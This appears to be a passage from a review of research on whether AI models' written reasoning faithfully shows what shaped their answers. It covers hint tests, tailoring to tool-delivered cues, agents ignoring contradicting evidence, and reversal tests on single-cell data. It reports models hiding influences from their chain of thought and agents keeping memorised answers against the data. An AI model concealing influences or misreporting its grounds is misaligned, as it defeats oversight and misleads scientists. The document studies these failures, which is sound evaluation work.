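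Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that suggested answers and similar cues swayed models on a range of reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues. In 2025, Yanda Chen's team at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Anthropic then trained Claude on harder tasks, expecting it to mention hints more often if it needed its chain of thought more. The improvement was modest and soon levelled off.

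Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions, many of them graduate-level science, and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint had changed the answer. The models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably mention the hint more often.

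These rates depend heavily on how one judges whether a model has mentioned the hint. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. His alternative was a keyword search, with three other models voting on the cases where the search found nothing.

| Hint | Mentioned, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentioned, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
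| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search accepted any reference to a professor. Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint, so it could reject a chain that mentioned the professor but presented the answer as the model's own work. Claude's standard is more useful to a scientist, but applying it requires more judgement.

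Some of the switches may have happened by chance. The sixth kind of hint only moved the target option to first place, and it produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If chance produced as many switches with the hint about an earlier conversation, it would account for 186 of that hint's 650. Leaving those out would raise the mention rate from 35.5% to about 50%, which is still low.

Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but a simpler explanation is that the final answers were short because the prompt asked for one option. Either way, a scientist who reads only the explanation in the final answer misses much of what the model wrote. A log should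 therefore include the chain of thought if the developer makes it available.

The test works only on models that still use planted hints. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used them much less often than the company's earlier models did, which left fewer cases to examine.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

A research agent receives most of its information from tools. If it opens a physician's notes and learns that she already favours fish oil, it might lean towards fish oil too, but give only pharmacological reasons.

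Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this kind of influence on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The questions concerned matters such as politics and ethics, and each came with a cue about what the user prefers. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The researchers measured how often an answer followed the cue (F), and how often the chain of thought behind such an answer stated a decision to tailor it to the user (D). The share of answers with undisclosed tailoring is then

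$$U = F \times (1 - D)$$

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those come with a stated decision, U is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and U was 3 to 21 percentage points higher. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed tailoring became more common with cues in the user's message. A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, also tried to detect the tailoring. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one a little over 70% of the time, and seeing the chain of thought raised this by at most two percentage points.

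The measure probably counts some coincidences as influence. Every question appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues but always took a side would match them half the time. The observed rates were between 43% and 58%. If models pay less attention to cues from tools, more of the matches in that condition are coincidences, and in those cases there is no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the same model had not taken a firm position without the cue. The two GPT-OSS models are better evidence of undisclosed influence, because they often followed the cues and rarely said so.

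### Reasoning that the model has to write down

Some researchers think hint tests make written reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to look for arguments for C, and those written arguments might determine the answer. When allowed to write more, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings.

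*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the distinction more exact. Information can travel from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer, or directly from the prompt to the answer. The written reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, and necessary if the model could not have reached the answer without it. The chemist's agent wrote a rationale that was sufficient, because anyone who reads it would also conclude "calcium", but not necessary, because the agent could have got the answer from the file name alone. If the professor's hint affects the answer through the written arguments, those arguments are necessary but incomplete. The reader can check them but can't see why the model looked for arguments for C.

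There is good reason to expect that long problems require written reasoning. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) report that a version of this measure has grown only slowly across open-weight models in recent years, but they warn that some new architectures could change this.

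In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, regards the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work a model can't do without writing it out, and concludes that the practical question is whether it contains enough information for monitoring. Dhoot tested 11 models and found that they often followed simple hints without disclosing it, but that hints requiring a calculation barely changed how often they chose the hinted answer. This fits METR's argument, although models that seldom follow complex hints provide little evidence of whether they would disclose using them.

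Faithfulness depends on whether the model can reach its answer without writing anything down. Anthropic's finding that models were less faithful on harder questions is consistent with this, because a hint such as "the answer is C" takes no work to use, however hard the question is, and is more useful when the question is hard.

How much a rationale shows about why a model proposed a scientific hypothesis varies greatly with the number of reasoning steps required. Deriving a molecule from a spectrum takes many dependent steps, so the model probably relied heavily on its written work. Proposing fish oil for Raynaud's takes one remembered association, or two links at most, which a model can handle in its layers without written steps. Rationales may therefore be least informative for the hypotheses that readers are most tempted to accept because the rationale is fluent.

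*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs with ordinary prompts that contain no planted hints, though at fairly low rates. One sign was a step that the same model labeled illogical when asked about it in a separate run.

### What agents do with their results

A trace (the full sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results) can be faithful and still contain poor reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues, whose study contrasted language-model agents with DENDRAL, examined the agents' reasoning in more than 25,000 runs across eight domains. Some tasks mainly required carrying out a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, building a model of a catalyst's surface, training a model to predict a material's properties, or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required forming and testing hypotheses: identifying ions in a solution,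 working out a molecule from its spectra, and inferring a hidden electrical circuit. Planning a chemical synthesis was in between.

The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and tool calls in a single stream of text. In the other scaffold, it makes tool calls in a structured format. The best agents had nearly perfect scores on guided simulations but scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the ion and spectrum tasks.

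Such traces are usually too long for people to review, as Lotz and Wenzel (2026) point out in *Research with AI Agents*. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label about 620 of them, all from ReAct. Claude marked each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement or a commitment to an answer. It then linked related steps, such as a test to its result, a result to the hypothesis it contradicted, or an old hypothesis to its revision. A program searched the resulting graphs for patterns.

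| Pattern found in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected but not used | 81% | 77% | 35% | 68% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% | 53% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% | 7% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how many hydrogen atoms occupy each kind of position. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the ester's spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, reasoning that simulations can contain errors. The written reasoning is useful here because anyone who read it would know not to trust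 the answer.

The 68% is the share of tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, so the agents may still have used most of the evidence in those tasks. Claude performed best but also had the highest rate, probably in part because it made more tool calls and had more results to overlook. The rate was also higher for procedural tasks (82%) than for those that required hypotheses (60%), and a routine result may need no response.

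The labelling may have inflated the figure too. Evidence counted as unused if no link led from it to a later step, and Claude was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of. Claude also read the traces in windows of 20 messages, so it could miss a result that the agent used much later. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links, but they appear to have judged the ones Claude had added, so their check would not reveal many that it had missed. An agent may also use a result without saying so in writing, as Gema and colleagues' experiment with tool results suggests.

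The 26% also needs careful reading, because it is a share of all traces, including those in which the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. A more informative figure is the share of traces with a contradiction that the agent never resolved, which was 23% for Claude, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS. Each of these traces is a clear failure that a scientist would want to know about.

### Does the scaffold matter?

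Ríos-García and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to find what predicted success. The language model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions for each domain, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the agents' reasoning, and that developers need to train models to reason better.

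These shares depend on what the experiment varied. The language models differed greatly in ability, while both scaffolds ran much the same loop and differed mainly in how the model expressed its tool calls. The choice between two such similar scaffolds would explain little of the difference in results, but a different scaffold might still perform much better.

Neither scaffold kept a registry of hypotheses, used a second model as a critic, or blocked an answer that had an unresolved contradiction. Ríos-García and colleagues say they left out multi-agent and other advanced designs. Their result is good evidence that a plain loop with tools does not make a model reason carefully, but it is little evidence about systems such as EviGraph, which inspects the chain of evidence before it starts writing.

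A further experiment also supports their conclusion. They started some agents with steps from an earlier successful run, including its reasoning and results. When the task was to predict a material's properties, one or two steps were enough to improve the success rate. For ions, spectra and synthesis planning, a good start was not enough, and the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. A scaffold could still catch some failures. In the isopropyl case, a program that checked for a contradiction without a later revision, one of the patterns in the study, could have sent the answer back to the agent, though the agent might still not have found the right molecule.

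All three models are now out of date. GPT-OSS, which revised its hypotheses least often of the three, is a reasoning model, although Science News reports that nobody had yet tried the benchmark on agents built with reasoning models. Newer models may well do better, and researchers can test them because the tasks are public.

### Hypotheses as deductions

A rationale is easier to check if it has a fixed form. In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a deduction from laws and particular conditions, an account now called the deductive-nomological model:

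$$\frac{L_1, \dots, L_r \qquad C_1, \dots, C_k}{E}$$

The laws L and the conditions C must together entail the phenomenon E, and the deduction must fail without the laws. The fish-oil hypothesis could take this form:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Law | Fish oil makes blood less viscous |
| Law | If viscous blood causes a patient's attacks, making it less viscous makes them rarer |
| Condition | Viscous blood causes this patient's attacks |
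| Condition | The patient takes fish oil |
| Phenomenon | The patient's attacks become rarer |

The first condition is the weak point, since viscous blood might accompany the attacks without causing them. This is easy to miss in a fluent paragraph, but the deduction doesn't work unless the condition holds. Most medical reasoning also doesn't fit such a strict deductive form. Fish oil doesn't thin everyone's blood by a useful amount, so the first "law" is a tendency and the conclusion is only probable.

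*DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to generate hypotheses. A language model extracts a phenomenon from a research paper, describes the process that produces it, and identifies the general properties involved. It then looks for laws that relate those properties, ranks them, and builds an explanation from the highest-ranked ones.

The method includes a description of the process because a deduction can be valid without explaining anything. For example, the law "a storm follows whenever the barometer falls" and the fact that the barometer fell together imply a storm, but the barometer didn't cause it. Lin and colleagues therefore restrict the search to properties that take part in the process. This helps only if the model describes the process correctly.

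Language models and human experts rated the pipeline's data science hypotheses above those from direct prompting. Lin and colleagues turned the two highest-scoring ones into working algorithms. One lowers the theoretical complexity of a transformer with little loss of performance, and the other represents words with far fewer parameters and still performs competitively. The results are useful, but the pipeline also retrieves laws, ranks them and checks for novelty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the deductive form contributed. An algorithm can also work for reasons other than the laws in its rationale.

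### Labelling each step

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHE*, tested whether models can lay out an existing scientific argument step by step. Ten models received the introductions of 70 articles from *Nature Communications*, with statements from the abstracts of the works they cite. Each model had to build a tree that leads to the article's central idea, and label every step as one of three kinds of inference:

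- Deduction applies a general rule to a case.
- Induction draws a common pattern from several cases.
- Abduction proposes an explanation for an observation, using existing knowledge.

The labels show a reader what to check. If Kosmos had labelled its conclusion about nucleotides as abduction, a reader would naturally have asked what else could explain the measurements.

No model did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode had the largest share of correct steps, 41.4%. Claude Opus 4's correct steps covered the largest share of key concepts, 69.7%, but only 24.2% of its steps were correct.

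Much of the models' difficulty was with the format. A step that combined labels from different kinds of inference counted as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. GPT-4o got only 15.8% of its steps right overall, but about 60% of those in the proper format, which implies that only about a quarter of its steps were in that format. Grok 3 got 33.1% right overall, but between 74% and 87% of those in the proper format, depending on the kind of inference. The models therefore understood scientific argument better than their overall scores suggest, and a program that enforced the format might recover much of the difference.

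Three of the ten models being tested also judged the steps, by majority vote. Their judgments agreed with human judgments more than 88% of the time. Li and colleagues don't report how scientists score on the same task, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from arguments that anyone would find hard to divide into such steps.

Both formats help a reader judge whether a rationale is valid, but they don't make it faithful. A model can choose its answer first and then write a deduction to fit, just as it can choose an answer and find a citation to support it afterwards.

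One way around this is to compute the answer from the rationale. In Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues that Young describes, a model translates a question into a program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The chemist's agent could write a program that looks up the measured colour of the flame in a table and returns the ion. The chemist can read the program, enter a different colour and see the answer change. But the model could still have seen the file name and written the table to produce "calcium", so she should supply the table herself. The method also works only for questions that can be written as programs, and the question of what might help in Raynaud's can't be.

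## How can one test whether an answer depended on the evidence?

To find out what her agent relied on, the chemist with the flame test has to change something the agent can see, such as the file name, and run it again. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) do this with agents that analyse biological data, but they change the data instead of the file name. They also give a short argument for why reading the rationale, however carefully, can't settle the question.

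### Why one run is not enough

Two agents could both open the chemist's data, record an orange-red flame and answer "calcium" in the same words, even though only one agent's answer depends on the flame. If the flame had been lilac, that agent would have answered "potassium", but the other, which goes by the file name, would still have answered "calcium". Because their logs are identical when the flame is orange-red, a judge who receives only the log, the answer and the official answer must give both agents the same score.

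Zhang and Li turn this into a general proposition. For any log and answer that an agent produces on some data, there are two possible agents that would produce the same log and answer on those data but respond differently from each other to some altered version. The proof constructs two agents that take the same steps on the original data, but on the altered data one changes its answer and the other keeps it. A more capable judge or a more detailed log would not help, because the judge never sees the altered data.

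The proof works only if the alteration changes a tool-call result that the agents receive, a condition the paper leaves unstated. In the paper's set-up, data can reach the answer only through these results, so two agents that behave alike on the original data can't otherwise diverge. A log can therefore rule out dependence on a file's contents by showing that the agent never opened the file, although it can't establish dependence.

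### Three ways to edit the data

The main questions come from BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, Zhang and Li chose in advance a simple calculation, the reference statistic, that identifies the option the data support. They then prepared versions of the data in which the evidence for that option was intact, missing or reversed.

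One question asks which of four genes (PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7) marked endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and the correct answer is the gene with the largest value.

| Version | Edit | Option the data support | Appropriate response |
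|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Preserved | Shuffle the cells and genes, and rename the cells and donors | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | None | Change the answer, or report that the data can't decide |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 | PAX7 |

An answer that responds in this way has what Zhang and Li call evidence grounding. For other questions, they removed the patients needed for a comparison or removed some of the cells of one type.

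The team applied each edit to every copy of the measurements in a file, recalculated the statistic, and accepted the version only if the result was the intended one. They also passed every version, including the original, through one program that removed traces that could reveal an edit. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file, and the original files contained precomputed summaries that would have revealed the old values.

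A single statistic could decide only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions. Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the original data did not support the official answer, which left 18.

### "The only option left"

When Claude Opus 5.5 received the tendon data without PECAM1, it detected that the gene was missing. It still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and received full marks under the official scoring. The choice was defensible because the other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, but the data no longer contained any measurement of PECAM1.

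Six agents answered this question in 16 runs. They chose PECAM1 in all 16 on the original data and again after the deletion, although in three of the runs after the deletion Claude Haiku 4.5 reported that the data couldn't determine the answer. After the swap, the agents chose PAX7, which the data now supported, in five runs and kept PECAM1 in the other 11.

The main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), combines these responses:

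$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\left[\,a(E) = c^{*} \;\wedge\; \big(a(T_B E) \neq a(E) \,\vee\, \text{flag}(T_B E)\big) \;\wedge\; a(T_C E) = c'\,\right]$$

Here a(E) is the answer on the original data E, and c* is the official answer. T_B E and T_C E are the withdrawn and reversed data, and c′ is the option that the reversed data support. The flag is an explicit statement that the data do not support an answer. The symbols ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or". A run counts only if the agent answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or raises the flag when the data are withdrawn, and chooses c′ when they are reversed. On the tendon question, only the three Haiku runs meet all the conditions, so EGA is 3/16, or 19%, although accuracy is 100%.

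### Accurate answers that ignore the data

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Follows the reversal | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni, using Sonnet 5 | 100% | – | 67% | 39% |

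On average, the three Claude agents in the top rows answered 95% of the 18 questions correctly with the data files, but their EGA was only 41%. Without the files, they averaged 83% when given the question and a short background, and 78% when given the question alone.

When an edit preserved the evidence, the Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, exactly as often as when they reran the original data. Chance therefore does not explain why answers changed after the other edits. When the evidence was withdrawn, the agents reported in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to determine the answer, but they still gave the official answer in 84% of those runs. When the evidence was reversed, they followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%.

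The 41% excludes some answers that depended on the data. An agent that keeps PECAM1 after the deletion but switches to PAX7 after the swap fails the withdrawal condition, yet its answer clearly responds to the data. About one in five correct runs showed this pattern. The 61% is probably the better measure of how often the data could change the answer. It still doesn't measure how much the data contributed to the original answer, because an agent might use both data and memory when they agree, and fall back on memory when they don't.

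Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest EGA. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after evidence was withdrawn without reporting that anything was missing. An agent that guesses would also do this. A strict version of EGA requires the agent to report the missing evidence, and every agent scored between 17% and 28% on it.

### Hiding the gene names

An agent might keep the official answer because it can't analyse the data well enough, or because what it learned in training overrides the analysis. To test which explanation was right, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in the text and data of ten questions with a code such as G21386. The measurements stayed the same, but a model could no longer recall what a gene was known for.

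| Claude agents, ten questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Follows the reversal | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

The agents were clearly able to do the analysis. Their accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options when they had no data, but barely changed when they had the data. One question remained easy without data because the models recognised the study from its background. Excluding that question makes little difference, as the rate at which the agents followed the reversal still rises from 54% to 93%.

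Codes also remove any reason to suspect a mistake. A biologist would be surprised to find PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, in the lining of blood vessels, but nobody can tell that G21386 is active in the wrong cells. The experiment therefore shows that gene names made the agents resist the reversed data, but not whether the agents recalled the answer without much thought or examined the data and judged them wrong. The main experiment gives some evidence against recall, because the agents followed the reversal slightly more often when their answer without data had been right (62%) than when it had been wrong (57%). This comparison mixes different questions, though, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with codes.

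Codes helped less after a withdrawal. The agents checked the three genes they could find, saw that none fitted, and chose the missing one.

### Judges that reward the old answer

Zhang and Li also tested whether the usual ways of scoring agents reward following the evidence. They compared runs that followed a reversal with runs that didn't, and calculated how often the run that followed it scored higher, counting a tie as half. A good scoring method should come close to 1, and one that favored neither kind of run would get 0.5. The official score got 0.11. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which judged each run from a condensed log, got 0.12 and 0.10.

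The official score was bound to fail because it marks every answer against the old key. The judges also failed partly because their instructions included the same key and no warning that the data might have changed. But they could read the agents' admissions. One question concerned deep tooth decay, and the team had removed all cells from patients who had it. Agents on three scaffolds each reported that no such sample was present, then gave the official answer, the gene VCAM1, based on its known function. The Opus judge gave each agent 7 out of 10.

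The agents' own reports were more informative. Each agent had to state whether the data supported its answer. After a reversal, the Claude agents claimed full support in 84% of the runs that followed the data, but in only 13% of those that kept the old answer. A scientist who has only one run to judge from would benefit from asking for such a statement.

Automatic reviewers have a similar weakness when they assess whole papers. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compares edits that break a paper's research logic with harmless ones, such as changing American spelling to British.

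### Three repairs and a different design

| Repair | What improved | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Add the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" | Credit for the old answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%, and no agent chose the new option on the original data | After a reversal, credit for the old answer fell only from 30% to 21% |
| Tell the judge that matching the official answer is not enough | The Opus judge's result on reversals rose from 0.12 to 0.83, and the GPT judge's from 0.10 to 0.73 | Some answers still earned credit after the evidence for them had gone |
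| Compare the agent's new answer with its own earlier answer | Agents get credit for following the data even if their estimates are imprecise | It needs an edit with an exactly known effect, and both answers can be wrong |

The last repair comes from a test on four synthetic genetics problems in another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro. One of them asks how much the strength of a DNA loop differs between cases and controls. When Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, Opus changed its estimate from 1.87 to −1.87, as it should have. Both estimates still scored zero, as an agent that ignored the swap would have, because they were too far from the true values of 2.40 and −2.40.

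One can also build the check into the research system. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) presents DiscoPER, which writes a statistical test for every hypothesis and accepts the hypothesis only if it passes on two separate parts of the data. Its developers altered the data to reverse five well-known ecological patterns, for example by moving most sightings of fungi from autumn to spring. The language model kept proposing many hypotheses from its own knowledge, but the tests rejected those that the altered data did not support. The accepted claims therefore depend on the data, even if the ideas came from memory. This check works only for hypotheses that the available data can test, which leaves out most proposals based on reading.

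### Is it wrong to distrust strange data?

In one question, the team altered the data so that RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, appeared to be active in cone cells instead. Sonnet found a level of about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from known biology. A good scientist doesn't accept every surprising measurement, and a retina specialist would probably suspect these labels too.

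Zhang and Li reply that most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. They also point out that some reversals look biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, and agents followed even these in only 67% of runs. These replies are convincing for the runs that never mentioned a conflict. They don't fully answer the RHO case, where the most useful response would be that the data favour cones but may be mislabelled. An agent that responds this way gets no credit under EGA unless it also selects "cones".

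A model can also follow the evidence too readily. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models reports of real clinical trials with the treatment replaced by a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The models overwhelmingly accepted the results, even for treatments such as heroin. Even when the models were prompted to be sceptical, swapping the real treatments for the false ones raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Such a model would do well on a test of whether it follows reversed evidence, so that test needs to be paired with a check of whether the model flags implausible evidence.

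Another objection is that multiple choice forces an agent to choose an answer. The results with the added option show that this explains much of what happened after withdrawals, and it is why EGA accepts an explicit statement as well as a changed answer. It doesn't explain the reversals, because there the data supported one of the listed options.

Zhang and Li acknowledge that 18 questions is a small number. They built and verified every edit by hand, and each version required a full run of the agent. Opus follows an estimated 59% of reversals, with a 95% interval from 39% to 80%, so the ranking of the agents is very uncertain. The general pattern is more certain, since it appears in all six agents and remains when Zhang and Li leave out two questions that allow another reasonable analysis. However, one simple statistic is enough to answer each question, and agents may treat evidence differently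 when the analysis is less clear-cut.

### Removing a passage

The same test could work on a hypothesis from the literature. For fish oil and Raynaud's, one could remove the 1989 trial from the retrieved passages, or reverse its result, and ask the model again.

The nearest equivalent to a withdrawal is in *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a literature agent that research groups can run on their own computers. Its developers turned off web access and asked 50 questions from the set used to test PaperQA2, once with the source papers in the collection and once without. Removing the papers reduced accuracy from 40–64%, depending on the language model, to 4% for all three models. Without the papers, the models declined to answer 80% to 89% of the questions they had answered correctly with them. This is much better than the single-cell agents did, probably because the questions concern obscure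 findings and the software has an explicit way to report that a paper is missing. The developers did not test reversals.

Removing a paper from the collection doesn't remove it from the model's memory. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six systems whether research questions were still open. The systems often hedged, for instance by calling an open question partly studied. Replacing the most closely related paper with one that shared only the topic reduced hedging by 47 percentage points when the model did not remember the original paper, but by only 14 when it did. If a hypothesis stays the same after a famous paper is removed, it may still come from the model's memory of that paper.

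A model can also guess the correct answer after the evidence is removed. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) reports a test in which researchers hid the decisive entry in an agent's records. The model appropriately declined to answer in only one of 160 cases, and in 72 it still gave the answer that the hidden entry supported. Since the hidden entry could take only a few values, many of these 72 answers were probably guesses.

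In the closest study for research ideas, Wang and colleagues removed retrieved papers one at a time. The models did not write a new idea after each removal, so the study can't show whether they would have proposed something else. The researchers also asked the models to list the papers they had used. The list included the paper with the largest measured influence for 78% of the parts of an idea, compared with 53% when the researchers swapped in the list given for a different idea. In one miss, the model did not list a paper from which its proposal had taken its method and part of its title.

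*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests whether a model's forecasts depended on news articles by removing each article and having the model forecast again. In 460 cases, the removal changed the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning showed no detectable change, so a reader could not have told from it that the article mattered.

### Reversing a passage

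A finding is harder to reverse in text than in a column of numbers because it may appear in the title, the abstract and several other papers. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) uses a sensible procedure for factual questions, in which a program replaces the answer throughout the relevant paragraphs, including titles. The researchers keep a pair of texts only if a second model gives the old answer from the original and the new answer from the edited version.

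The test also needs a comparison edit that shouldn't change the answer, because models can be sensitive to such edits too. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six models two biomedical documents that contradicted each other. Reversing only the order of the documents changed 11.4% to 25.2% of the answers.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that a test can mislead when it lacks a baseline. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment by Wallat and colleagues in which adding a phrase from an answer to another document attracts a citation to that document. When they added the phrase to a document that the model had already cited for a different sentence, the answer cited that document 79% to 90% of the time. The rate without the phrase was 100%, because they had selected documents that the model already cited, so the high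 rate was not evidence that the phrase attracted citations. When they used documents that the model had retrieved but not cited, the phrase attracted citations for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia.

*EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) adds, removes or contradicts the evidence for 40 questions in a single test. Gemini 3.5 Flash handled 94.4% of all cases correctly but still gave an answer in 5% of those with contradictory evidence. Subtler edits can also cause errors. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), a model given the statement that not all of six sensors had passed a test concluded that some had, although possibly none had.

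None of these studies reverses a finding in a paper and then has the model propose a new scientific hypothesis. Sourav and colleagues came close when they put false facts into graphs about battery materials, but an open-ended proposal has no single correct response to a false fact. Starting with hypotheses that predict an increase or a decrease would be easier. For example, if fish oil lowers blood viscosity and high viscosity causes Raynaud's attacks, the model should predict that fish oil reduces attacks. If the passages are edited to consistently report that fish oil raises viscosity, it should predict more attacks. Researchers could run this test with the real names and again with codes in place of "fish oil" and "Raynaud's", to see how much the model's memory of Swanson's case keeps it from changing its prediction.

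## Does traceability matter if the hypothesis can be tested anyway?

Editing the evidence and rerunning a model takes time that a scientist could spend in the laboratory. If the hypothesis is that a drug kills leukaemia cells, she can put the drug on the cells and count the survivors. The count does not depend on why the model suggested the drug.

### The case for ignoring origins

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaves, regardless of how Kekulé thought of it. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) from what supports it (the context of justification). Karl Popper had made a similar distinction a few years earlier, leaving the origin of theories to psychology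 and holding that the logic of science begins with testing them.

Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a hypothesis is true does not depend on how anyone thought of it.
2. Scientists find out whether it is true by testing it, and the test makes no use of its origin.
3. A hypothesis that passes its tests is therefore equally well supported whether it came from an expert, a model or a dream.
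4. So a model that supplies enough good hypotheses is all a scientist needs, even if nobody can explain how it works.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification to defend opaque neural networks. He argues that philosophers were pessimistic about such networks because they neglected the wider process in which scientists use them. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world does not set out to deceive anyone. A model's rationale might persuade its user, but it can't change how cells respond in an experiment.

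The first three steps seem right, as long as the tests are good. Popper's criterion applies to the claim, not to the reasoning behind it, so Rasheed and colleagues go too far when they call the output of current research agents "scientifically unfalsifiable". They concede in the same sentence that experiments can test the final claims. The fourth step is the problem, because "enough" depends on what the tests cost and what the scientist wants to do with a success.

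Another version of the objection relies on the reliability of the process that produced the hypothesis, rather than on a test. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing how the retina works. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that matter to its result, and essentially opaque if that person could never know them all. He was writing about computer simulations, which have far too many steps for anyone to follow. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replied in 2018 with "computational reliabilism", the view that people can justifiably trust an opaque simulation if they have grounds to think it reliable. These grounds are verification and validation, robustness checks, a history of successes and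 failures, and expert knowledge.

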